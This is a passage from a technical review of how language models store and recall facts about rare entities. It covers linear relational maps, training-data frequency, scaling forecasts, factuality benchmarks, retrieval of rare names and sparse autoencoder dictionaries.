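Each threshold is an average over all the pairs in a relation. Suppose a relation pairs ten countries with their capitals, and nine of the pairs co-occur 100 times each while the tenth co-occurs 9,100 times. The average is 1,000 co-occurrences, which reaches the threshold for the larger OLMo model even though nine of the ten pairs are far below it. If the relation's causality score were above 0.9, the map would have to work for most of the rare pairs too.

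A rare entity's attribute may still be readable if the entity belongs to a relation with a good linear map. The model may be able to form the map from frequent pairs alone, and the map would then work for a rare country as long as the country's hidden state contains its capital in the usual form. Merullo and colleagues report causality by relation, so their results don't show how often rare members meet this condition.

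A small test suggests that a linear map often fails for rarer entities, even when the model can name the attribute correctly. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, named both cities correctly for all 22. A linear map from country to capital gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which they describe as rarer in text. For Kazakhstan, the map gave the country's own name, and for Morocco and Ivory Coast, it gave Paris.

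The numbers are small enough that the gap could be chance, and scoring by first token introduced a few errors, such as marking "Delhi" wrong because the expected answer was "New Delhi". Still, the test shows that a model can give correct answers that the map doesn't recover.

Merullo and colleagues found the same for stars and their constellations. The larger OLMo model answered 84% of these questions correctly when the prompt included five examples, but the map's causality was only 44%. On average, a star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times in the entire corpus. Some of the correct answers may not be stored facts, though the example is often taken to show that a model can store a rare fact without storing it linearly. The dataset includes names such as "rho01 Cnc", in which "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so a model that knows the abbreviations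 could work out the answer from the name. GPT-J's knowledge of chief executives is better evidence, because a company's name seldom reveals who runs it.

In the data from Merullo and colleagues, good linear maps form consistently above the co-occurrence threshold, but they sometimes form below it as well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) overstates this result when it summarizes the study as showing that linear maps fail to emerge when co-occurrence is low.

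### Tests on newer models

Rohweder and colleagues also repeated the comparison with corpus counts in OLMo 3, using 28 relations.

| Count compared with the quality of the map | Merullo and colleagues, causality | Rohweder and colleagues, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object alone | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Co-occurrence predicted map quality much less well in OLMo 3, where it did no better than counts of the object alone. Some of the difference may come from the methods, since Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, compared ranks instead of raw values, and counted documents instead of training sequences. They also included relations such as a first name and its typical religion, where co-occurrence may predict map quality as poorly as it does for common-sense relations. The correlations are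 also imprecise because they are based on only 28 relations. The link between frequency and linear maps therefore probably holds in newer models, but the figure of 0.82 may be too high as a general estimate.

Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor in the words a model associates with a name before it is asked a specific question. They averaged the Jacobian over prompts such as "Spain is known for" and applied it to the hidden state for another country, which gave a ranking of the words the model associates with that country. One version of the method subtracts what the country has in common with others, which for Russia leaves words such as "vodka" and "Kremlin". They then checked how high the model's answer to a specific question, such as the country's capital, appeared in this ranking.

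Across the 28 relations, the correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74, although the calculation used no information about the relations. The paper concludes that a map works when the attribute is already prominent in the representation of the subject. In the six other models tested, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and it was 0.55 in the largest, Qwen3.8 27B.

The score was much less useful for individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between this method's ranking of the model's answer and the map's ranking of it was 0.24. One reason is that the hidden state for an obscure person's name may represent someone else. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top-ranked token for his name was the beginning of "whistleblower", probably because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry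 Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. The last tokens of a name seem to have more influence than the first name on which person the model represents.

Faithfulness scores can also overstate how well a map works. Faithfulness was 59% for the relation between people and their universities, but for 54 of the 91 people the model's answer was just the token "University". The first score for presidents' birth years was 100%, because the tokenizer had made the space before each year a separate token and both the model and the map had predicted that space. The corrected score was 74%. Maps did worst when the attribute was a person's name, with faithfulness of 7% for people's fathers, 7% for their mothers and 5% for companies' chief executives.

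These low scores may reflect a weakness of the Jacobian method more than of the models. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on many more examples per relation. It found answers linearly encoded in the output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, where the Jacobian method had found no linear encoding. The best layer had an average mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

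In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues also criticize the Jacobian approximation as crude. They trained a probe to match the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, and it detected linear structure that an adapted version of the Jacobian method missed. Results varied between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, between layers and between wordings of the same question. The tests covered properties of sentences, such as tense, so they don't show how well probes work on rare entities. Still, an auditor whose linear map fails to recover a fact about an obscure name has only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

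A linear map produces an output for any hidden state, so getting an answer from one is also weak evidence that the model knows the fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about invented entities in 15 relations. When the relation was more linear, the models more often made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A model with 123 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.58. For example, models placed the invented landmark Tedoso Hall in the United States and the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

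Lu and colleagues suggest that the shared structure of a linear relation makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible answer about a subject it knows nothing about. They did not apply their maps to the invented names, so this explanation is untested. The correlation could also arise because relations with few common answers are easier both to guess and to map, but it persisted after controls for how concentrated the answers were.

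The tests on larger models don't settle whether the frequency thresholds fall as models grow. Rohweder and colleagues counted training text only for OLMo 3 7B. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) includes Qwen3.8-27B and controls for how often each subject appears in Dolma. But Dolma is only a proxy for that model's training text, and the control counts only subjects, not pairs.

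### Estimating frequency from the maps

If frequency affects the quality of a map, a researcher may be able to use the map to estimate how often a name appeared in an unreleased corpus. Merullo and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For a fact such as John Lennon being the lead singer of the Beatles, the forest estimated either how often "The Beatles" appeared in the training text or how often the two names appeared together. They tested the forest only on relations it had not been trained on.

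One version of the estimate used only the probability the language model gave to the right answer and the model's accuracy on the question. Another also used measures of the map's faithfulness and causality. With these added measures, the estimated count of the object was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than without them. The average error fell from a factor of about 67 to about 8.

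The method also worked across models, though less well from GPT-J to OLMo. After training on OLMo, it estimated object counts for GPT-J within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when using only probabilities and accuracy and 31% when always guessing the average count. After training on GPT-J, it did so for OLMo 49% of the time, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

Estimates of how often two names appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. For OLMo, 68% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 67% for always guessing the average. Most pairs had similar counts, so the average was a good guess. Merullo and colleagues conclude that their method fails on this harder task, even though the quality of a relation's map depends more on how often the two names appear together than on how often either appears.

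The individual estimates for GPT-J show how unreliable the method can be:

| Fact used for the estimate | Name counted | Estimated count | Actual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park is in Australia | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| People in Brazil speak Portuguese | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Arcturus is in the constellation Boötes | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William's mother is Princess Diana | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
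| Prince Harry's mother is Princess Diana | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The two estimates for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, depending only on which of her sons the researchers used as the subject. The estimate from Prince Harry is about 200 times too low. The method was more accurate for a much rarer name, Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith. It estimated 59 mentions, and the actual count was 48.

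This method estimates how often the answer to a question appears in the training data, not how often its subject does. The fact about Menangle Park, a suburb of Sydney, gave a good estimate for Australia but none for the suburb. To estimate how often an engineer's name appeared, a researcher would need a question whose answer is that engineer, such as who someone's mother is or who runs a company. Linear maps are least faithful for such relations.

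## What larger models and retrieval change

Developers can improve a model's answers about an obscure engineer by training a larger model or letting the model look her up. A larger model needs fewer mentions to learn a fact. Retrieval augmentation gives a model relevant documents along with the question, so it can answer correctly even if it never learned the fact.

### A forecast from 2022

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as well as people do. For questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models, which have between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, against the logarithm of model size. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98).

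Kandpal and colleagues then extended the line until it reached the accuracy of human raters and of a strong question-answering system, which took more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters. The paper's introduction instead gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example of the size needed. They don't explain the thousandfold difference, though they note that the required size varies between models and datasets.

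Both figures are far outside the range of the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, but a model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be nearly six million times the size of the largest. A line that fits well over the first range can still be badly wrong over the second. Kandpal and colleagues also expected little help from bigger corpora, since collecting five times as much text usually improves accuracy only slightly.

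### Hard factual questions since then

Later benchmarks use different questions, so they test the forecast only indirectly. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, contains 4,326 short questions that were difficult for the best models of the time. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and many repetitive questions, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all missed. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the new set, 55.6 out of 100.

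*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, and kept only questions that a group of open models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% correctly, compared with 63% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% for GPT-5 mini.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on up to 1,400 questions, many of them about the founding years of institutions or the work of computer scientists. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. The smallest reference model, with half a billion parameters, could answer those in tier 1, while even Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer those in tier 7. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. Among 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores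 rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores.

Some of this close fit comes from how Li built the test. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not, which makes size look more decisive than it is. But other tests also find a strong link with size. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan and colleagues asked models about facts on which web documents disagree. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions that got no fully acceptable answer fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 41% at 9 billion and 9% at 397 billion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) found that recall of popular texts depends mainly on parameter count, even across developers with different training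 methods.

Models have therefore reached high accuracy on hard factual questions with far fewer parameters than forecast in 2022. The largest open model in Li's test has 1.6 trillion, about 600,000 times fewer than the forecast of 10¹⁸. These results don't refute the forecast for facts that only a few documents mention, because most of the newer questions have answers in Wikipedia or another well-known reference work.

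An S-curve may explain why the straight line overshot. Li argues that as models grow, accuracy on questions of a given difficulty stays near zero at first, then rises steeply and finally levels off. In Li's open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 30 points to accuracy on tier 4 but only 8 on tier 6 and 2 on tier 7. A line fitted to models near the flat bottom of the curve would greatly underestimate later gains. The BLOOM models were probably still near the bottom, since they answered few questions about rare facts correctly.

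Better training methods seem to have contributed little to the recent gains in recall. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a given size, accuracy improved by only 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. But on reasoning benchmarks, small new models often match much larger old ones. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a more compact method of reasoning, but it has to store the year an obscure museum opened because it can't work it out.

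### Knowing more and declining more

A model's score on these tests can also rise because it declines questions it would have answered wrongly. SimpleQA Verified marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then combines two percentages: the share of all questions the model answered correctly, *c*, and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly, *a*. The final score is their harmonic mean:

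$$F_1 = \frac{2ca}{c + a}.$$

If a model attempts all 100 questions and gets 50 right, *c*, *a* and its score are all 50. If another model attempts only 60 and gets 45 right, *c* is 45, *a* is 75 and its score is about 56. The second model scores higher although it gave fewer correct answers. It may be the better model for a user who wants to avoid false information, but its higher score doesn't show that it has learned more about rare entities.

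Li's scoring counts both wrong answers and refusals as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing and loses points whenever it declines a question it could have answered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, but the next two versions scored 67.6% and 61.9%. Converted to parameter counts, these scores would imply that the model had shrunk from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion. Li attributes the decline mostly to more frequent refusals and treats the size estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

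Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, is one source of this caution. Badhe and colleagues describe it as teaching models to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, because training penalizes a wrong answer more than no answer. Reasoning before answering, however, sometimes helps a model retrieve a fact already stored in its weights. Li tested 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest tier, where the models presumably had few stored facts to retrieve.

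Comparisons of different-sized models within one family, such as Qwen3.5, are better evidence of how size affects recall than comparisons between developers, because different developers' models also differ in how readily they refuse to answer.

### How much a parameter can hold

Researchers measure storage capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An institution's founding year, if it could be any of about 500 years, takes about 9 bits. Li cites two estimates of how much factual information a model can store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and a co-author estimated about 2 bits by training models on invented facts, and Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models.

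At 2 bits per parameter, storage space is not the main obstacle to a model knowing about obscure people. If ten basic facts about a person take 30 bits each, storing them for a billion people would take 300 billion bits, or 150 billion parameters. Several open models are much larger than that. A model also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned, so a billion people is only a rough upper limit for a model with 150 billion parameters.

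These estimates assume that each fact appears in training often enough for the model to learn it. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Developers usually make only about one pass through a pretraining corpus, because they prefer new text to repeated text. A large model may therefore have enough capacity to store a fact and still not learn it from two mentions. Kandpal and colleagues suggest making more passes over a smaller corpus, or changing the training objective so that the model focuses on important facts. Either change would help with rare entities only if the corpus still included the documents that mention them.

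Facts seem to be spread across all of a model's parameters, including those that are idle for most tokens. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters in such models predicted factual recall better (R² = 0.67) than the number active at a time (R² = 0.41).

### Why larger models need fewer mentions

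In experiments by Chang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each mention of an invented fact than a 1-billion-parameter model did. This is one reason size helps, since a model that retains more from each mention can learn a fact from fewer mentions, or from mentions that are further apart.

Superposition may be another reason, because directions overlap less in a model with more dimensions, so each item suffers less interference from the others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, start from the fact that two random directions in a space with *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. They assume that the strength of an item's signal grows with the number of times the corpus mentions it, *f*, raised to some power *b*. Leaving out constants, the model can recall the item if

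$$f^{\,b} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the simplest case, *b* is 1, and a model with four times as many dimensions needs half as many mentions. Larger models need fewer mentions but never zero, so frequency matters at any size. Dimensions increase much more slowly than parameters. One measurement that Smith and colleagues cite implies that a model with ten times as many parameters is only about 2.5 times as wide, which would reduce the required mentions by about 37%. They think width underestimates the number of relevant dimensions, and they present the argument as motivation for their formula, not a proof.

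To test the idea, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references were real and their details correct, and another model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a large index, and σ is a function that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality.

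By the formula, a larger model can match a smaller one's score on a much rarer topic. To score 0.5, a model with 70 billion parameters would need a topic with about 220,000 works, while a model with 405 billion would need only about 800. This comparison overstates what size does for a single entity, because a topic with more works also has more to remember, and most new papers on a topic add facts instead of repeating old ones. A paper's citation count more directly measures how often other documents mention it. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion version. The largest models still favored well-known papers, though this may be partly because the prompt let them choose which papers to list.

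Very small models hardly recalled papers and filled in a template instead. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters listed nine references for political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

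Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The estimate is loose, since their printed coefficients give about 33 trillion. It also extrapolates to about 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, though that is a much shorter extrapolation than the 2022 forecast. The study's other weaknesses are that the researchers couldn't see any model's training text and that Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, though his co-authors did the comparison with human judgments.

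For little-known people, the most relevant results come from Li's questions about computer scientists. Each question asked for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to them. Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably answer for a researcher with between 10 and 50 citations. Li left out researchers in AI and machine learning because their work is unusually common in the training data of leading models. A model may therefore represent an engineer at an AI company more strongly than a researcher in another field with the same number of citations.

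### One model's own list of entities

Benchmarks test only entities that researchers thought to ask about. To see how far a model's knowledge extends, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, let GPT-5.1 supply the entities. They asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then repeated this for each new entity in its answers. At each step, a smaller model used the context to decide whether a name referred to something already on the list, so that Munich the city and *Munich* the film had separate entries.

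After 70 days and about $7,000 in fees, the result, GPTKB 2.0, contained 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities. People checked a sample of 200 facts against the web and judged 94.5% to be true. Of 1,000 randomly chosen entities, 36.8% were not in Wikidata. Reviewers used descriptions written by GPT-5.1 to check these and confirmed that 90.5% were real. If the sample is representative, GPTKB 2.0 includes roughly 530,000 real entities that Wikidata lacks.

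GPTKB 2.0 has a long tail of rare entities, with 55.6% occurring only once and 83.6% fewer than five times. These counts measure how often an entity appears in the extracted facts, not how often its name appeared in GPT-5.1's training data, which OpenAI has not released. An entity that occurs once in GPTKB 2.0 might have been mentioned thousands of times in training, so we can't use these counts to determine how many mentions GPT-5.1 needed to learn a name.

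Some entries may also reflect good guesses instead of stored facts. The list includes 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", and a model that knows a university is large can reasonably infer that it has one. People are harder to guess this way, because other facts about a person rarely reveal their name.

The model could still have information about a person missing from the list. The search finds an entity only if GPT-5.1 names it when describing something else, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that many rare entities are probably missing. Coverage is also uneven, with about 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China in one of their counts. An engineer would probably appear if the model listed her among a company's founders, but not if it would name her only in response to a question the search didn't include.

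### Supplying the right text

Rare entities are no longer at a disadvantage when the question comes with text that answers it. Kandpal and colleagues supplied GPT-Neo models of up to 20 billion parameters with 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the correct answer to each question in the Natural Questions dataset. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for questions with few relevant documents in the training data.

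The usual trend also reversed when the models had the right paragraph. They did worse on questions with more relevant documents in the training data, as the human raters had, probably because questions about rare things are easier on average for anyone who has the text. The models could read and use unfamiliar names, so their poor closed-book results on questions about rare things came from not having learned the facts.

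In practice, no one picks out the right paragraph for the model. Kandpal and colleagues next used BM25, a standard search method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. They put the three highest-ranked Wikipedia paragraphs into the prompt. The models did better than without search at every level of frequency, and the gains were again largest for rare facts. But BM25 was somewhat less likely to find a paragraph containing the answer when a question had few relevant documents, so accuracy still depended partly on frequency.

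Search also narrows the gap between strong and weak models. The FACTS Leaderboard tests closed-book accuracy and accuracy with a search tool on separate sets of questions. The table shows six of the 15 models in the December 2025 results.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |
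| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

Across all 15 models, the best and worst closed-book scores were 61 points apart, while the scores with search were within 24 points of each other. A small model that stores few facts can still use a search tool fairly well. Because the two columns use different questions, the spread within each is more informative than the difference between them, which does not measure the gain from search.

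### Finding the right text

A search can also fail because a name is rare. Many modern systems use dense retrievers, which use a neural network to convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This works when a passage expresses the same idea in different words. But the network, like a language model, represents names poorly if they were rare in its training data. BM25 only matches words, so it doesn't need to have been trained on the name.

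In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on PopQA, a question set built to include unpopular entities. For each of three bands of entity frequency, they measured how often at least one of the top ten retrieved Wikipedia passages contained the answer. Contriever and NV-Embed are dense retrievers, as is RPDR, which they made by training Contriever further.

| Retriever | Frequency 10 to 100 | Frequency 100 to 10,000 | Frequency above 10,000 |
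|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

The dense retriever NV-Embed found the answer for 90% of questions about the most common entities but only 55% of those about the rarest, where BM25, a simple word-matching method, did better. BM25 had no such disadvantage with rare names, possibly because an unusual name occurs in few passages and so identifies the right ones. On a second benchmark, EntityQuestions, BM25 and the best existing dense retrievers performed about equally on the rarest entities.

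To train RPDR, Zhang and colleagues wrote tens of thousands of questions about rare entities from Wikidata. They kept those whose text a second network could reconstruct from the retriever's numerical representation, expecting these to be easier to learn. Training on randomly chosen questions, without this filter, raised the result for the rarest entities from 52.3% to 66.8%, so most of the improvement came from practice on rare names in general. The training questions came from the same database as PopQA and had a similar form, though the researchers excluded PopQA's own facts. The gain may therefore be smaller on questions that people write themselves.

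RPDR got better at distinguishing similar names, such as Pope John X and Pope John XIX, but still struggled with unusual spellings. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried sending each question to either RPDR or BM25, depending on the name, and this did better than using RPDR alone.

Retrieval can also replace a model's correct answer with a wrong one, for example when the search returns a passage about the wrong person. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues proposed retrieving only when an entity's popularity falls below a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each kind of fact, because a model can often give a person's country without retrieval but can seldom name the director of an obscure film. The rule needs a measure of popularity such as Wikipedia page views, but most people have no Wikipedia article. A system using the rule would have to treat them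 as unpopular, which would usually be right.

All of these tests search Wikipedia for answers that it contains. They don't show how well retrieval works for an engineer who has no article and appears online only on a staff page and a list of conference speakers. A web search might find those pages or return pages about someone else with the same name, and retrieval can't supply a fact that no document states.

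### A description in the prompt and a fact in the weights

A model that has just read a description of someone can answer questions about her as if it had learned about her in training. But facts learned in training are in the weights, and the model can use them whenever the name appears. Facts from a retrieved page exist only as tokens in the prompt and in the hidden states computed from them.

Suppose the prompt includes a page that names an engineer and says she "joined the ministry in 2019," and the user then asks about her by name. Attention can carry information from "ministry" to the new mention of her name, so the hidden state there may encode her employer, as it would for a famous person. But each hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones. If her name also appeared before the page, the hidden state at that first mention would be the same without the page, and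 would contain only what the model had learned in training or could guess from the name.

None of this changes the weights, so the model starts a new conversation with only what it learned in training. Some products save notes about earlier conversations and insert them into later prompts, but this is also retrieval. The description becomes part of the weights only if the developer later trains the model on it.

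Models also seem to abandon information from a prompt more readily than information from training, as they did with false facts in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. They might be less likely to abandon a true description of an unknown person than a false fact when either is given in a prompt.

An auditor who wants to know what training stored about a person should examine the model's response to her name with no description of her in the prompt. If the prompt includes a biography to help the model recognize her, a probe may read her employer and profession from the hidden states even though training stored neither.

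## Why learned feature dictionaries miss rare entities

To find out what a model has stored about a person, an auditor could give it only the person's name and list the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that activate. This works for Albert Einstein or Rosalind Franklin, because the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet include a latent for each of them. For an engineer with a few papers, the list will probably contain nothing specific to her. Because of how SAEs learn, this would often happen even if the model represented her distinctly.

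### What an SAE learns to do

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes how active each latent is for a given hidden state **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights for latent *i*, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The second layer, the decoder, has one direction **d**ᵢ for each latent. It rebuilds the hidden state by multiplying each direction by its latent's activation and adding up the results, along with a constant **b**:

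$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts both layers to minimize the average of this loss over a large sample of hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5 after scaling the hidden states to a standard average size.

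Suppose that each mention of Iceland adds a component of size 10 to the hidden state, in a direction that nothing else uses, and that λ is 5. Without a latent for Iceland, each mention adds 10² = 100 to the loss. With a latent whose direction has length 1, the best activation is 7.5, which leaves an error of 2.5² = 6.25 and adds a penalty of 5 × 7.5 = 37.5. The loss is then about 44, so the latent reduces it by about 56 per mention. In general, a latent for a component of size *s* reduces the loss by (*s* − λ/2)² per mention if *s* is greater than λ/2. If *s* is smaller than λ/2, here 2.5, the penalty outweighs the error removed, so the latent doesn't reduce the loss, however common the concept is.

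How much a latent lowers the average training loss also depends on how often its concept occurs. If Iceland comes up once in 100,000 tokens, its latent lowers the average loss by about 0.00056. If a village comes up once in a billion tokens, a latent for an equally strong component lowers the average loss by only one ten-thousandth as much. The village's latent would add very little to the penalty, which applies only while a latent is active, but it would take up a place in a dictionary of fixed size. Training reduces the loss most by giving each latent to the most frequent concept that doesn't have one yet.

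Rare concepts are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the same error in a latent's decoder direction produces a smaller correction when the latent's concept is rarer. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this effect of frequency, and reports that SAEs trained this way learn rare features better. One of its tests uses synthetic data with 16,384 known features and an SAE with the same number of latents. A real SAE has far fewer latents than there are concepts, and no training method can make it learn a name that never appears in its training sample.

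### Many latents for one concept

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use this reasoning to model how SAEs allocate latents. They assume each latent represents a single concept and the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept is proportional to 1/*i*^(1 + α). If every concept is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with *N* latents learns the *N* most common concepts.

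Some concepts may need more than one latent. For example, a model could represent the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight next to 1 a.m. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold. When they trained small SAEs on points from a circle, extra latents kept lowering the loss because each one could cover a narrower arc. The circle could take up dozens of latents before the gains stopped.

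Suppose that the loss on a concept with *n* latents is proportional to 1/*n* raised to the power β. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so there is always a little more to gain from another latent. The best allocation then gives the *i*-th concept, which has frequency *p*ᵢ, a number of latents

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that the SAE finds grows in proportion to the size of its dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the number grows more slowly:

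$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many concepts.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed just one latent. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

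The researchers leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but their evidence suggests that most don't. Their experiments produced a β of about 0.05 only when every point on the manifold was equally far from the center. When the distance varied, as it probably does in real models because a concept can be more or less strongly present, the gains stopped after about two latents per dimension. They also checked Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. If many latents covered one manifold, their directions would be nearly identical, but only a small fraction of latents had a very close neighbor.

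Their estimate of α is less convincing. They measured how steeply activation frequency falls from the most active latents to less active ones, found slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, and inferred that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But by their formula the slope should equal 1 + α, so slopes below 1 would make α negative and the wasteful allocation impossible. An SAE is therefore more likely to miss a rare name because it has too few latents than because of manifolds.

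### A frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured this shortage by checking which concepts had latents in their three dictionaries. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on its last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just meet this standard, but it would fail without his name.

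Claude could name all the London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

To see what the missing concepts had in common, they tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). They chose single-word names with few other meanings and estimated each name's frequency by searching a sample of text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and elements that were rare or absent in the text did not. The search also counted some false matches, such as the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

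The threshold frequency, at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of latents the dictionary used. That number excludes the many dead latents, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | In use | Even chance of a latent at roughly one mention per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
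| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many in use. Some of the latents counted as dead may work, because a latent for a very rare name would also be inactive on almost any sample of 10 million tokens.

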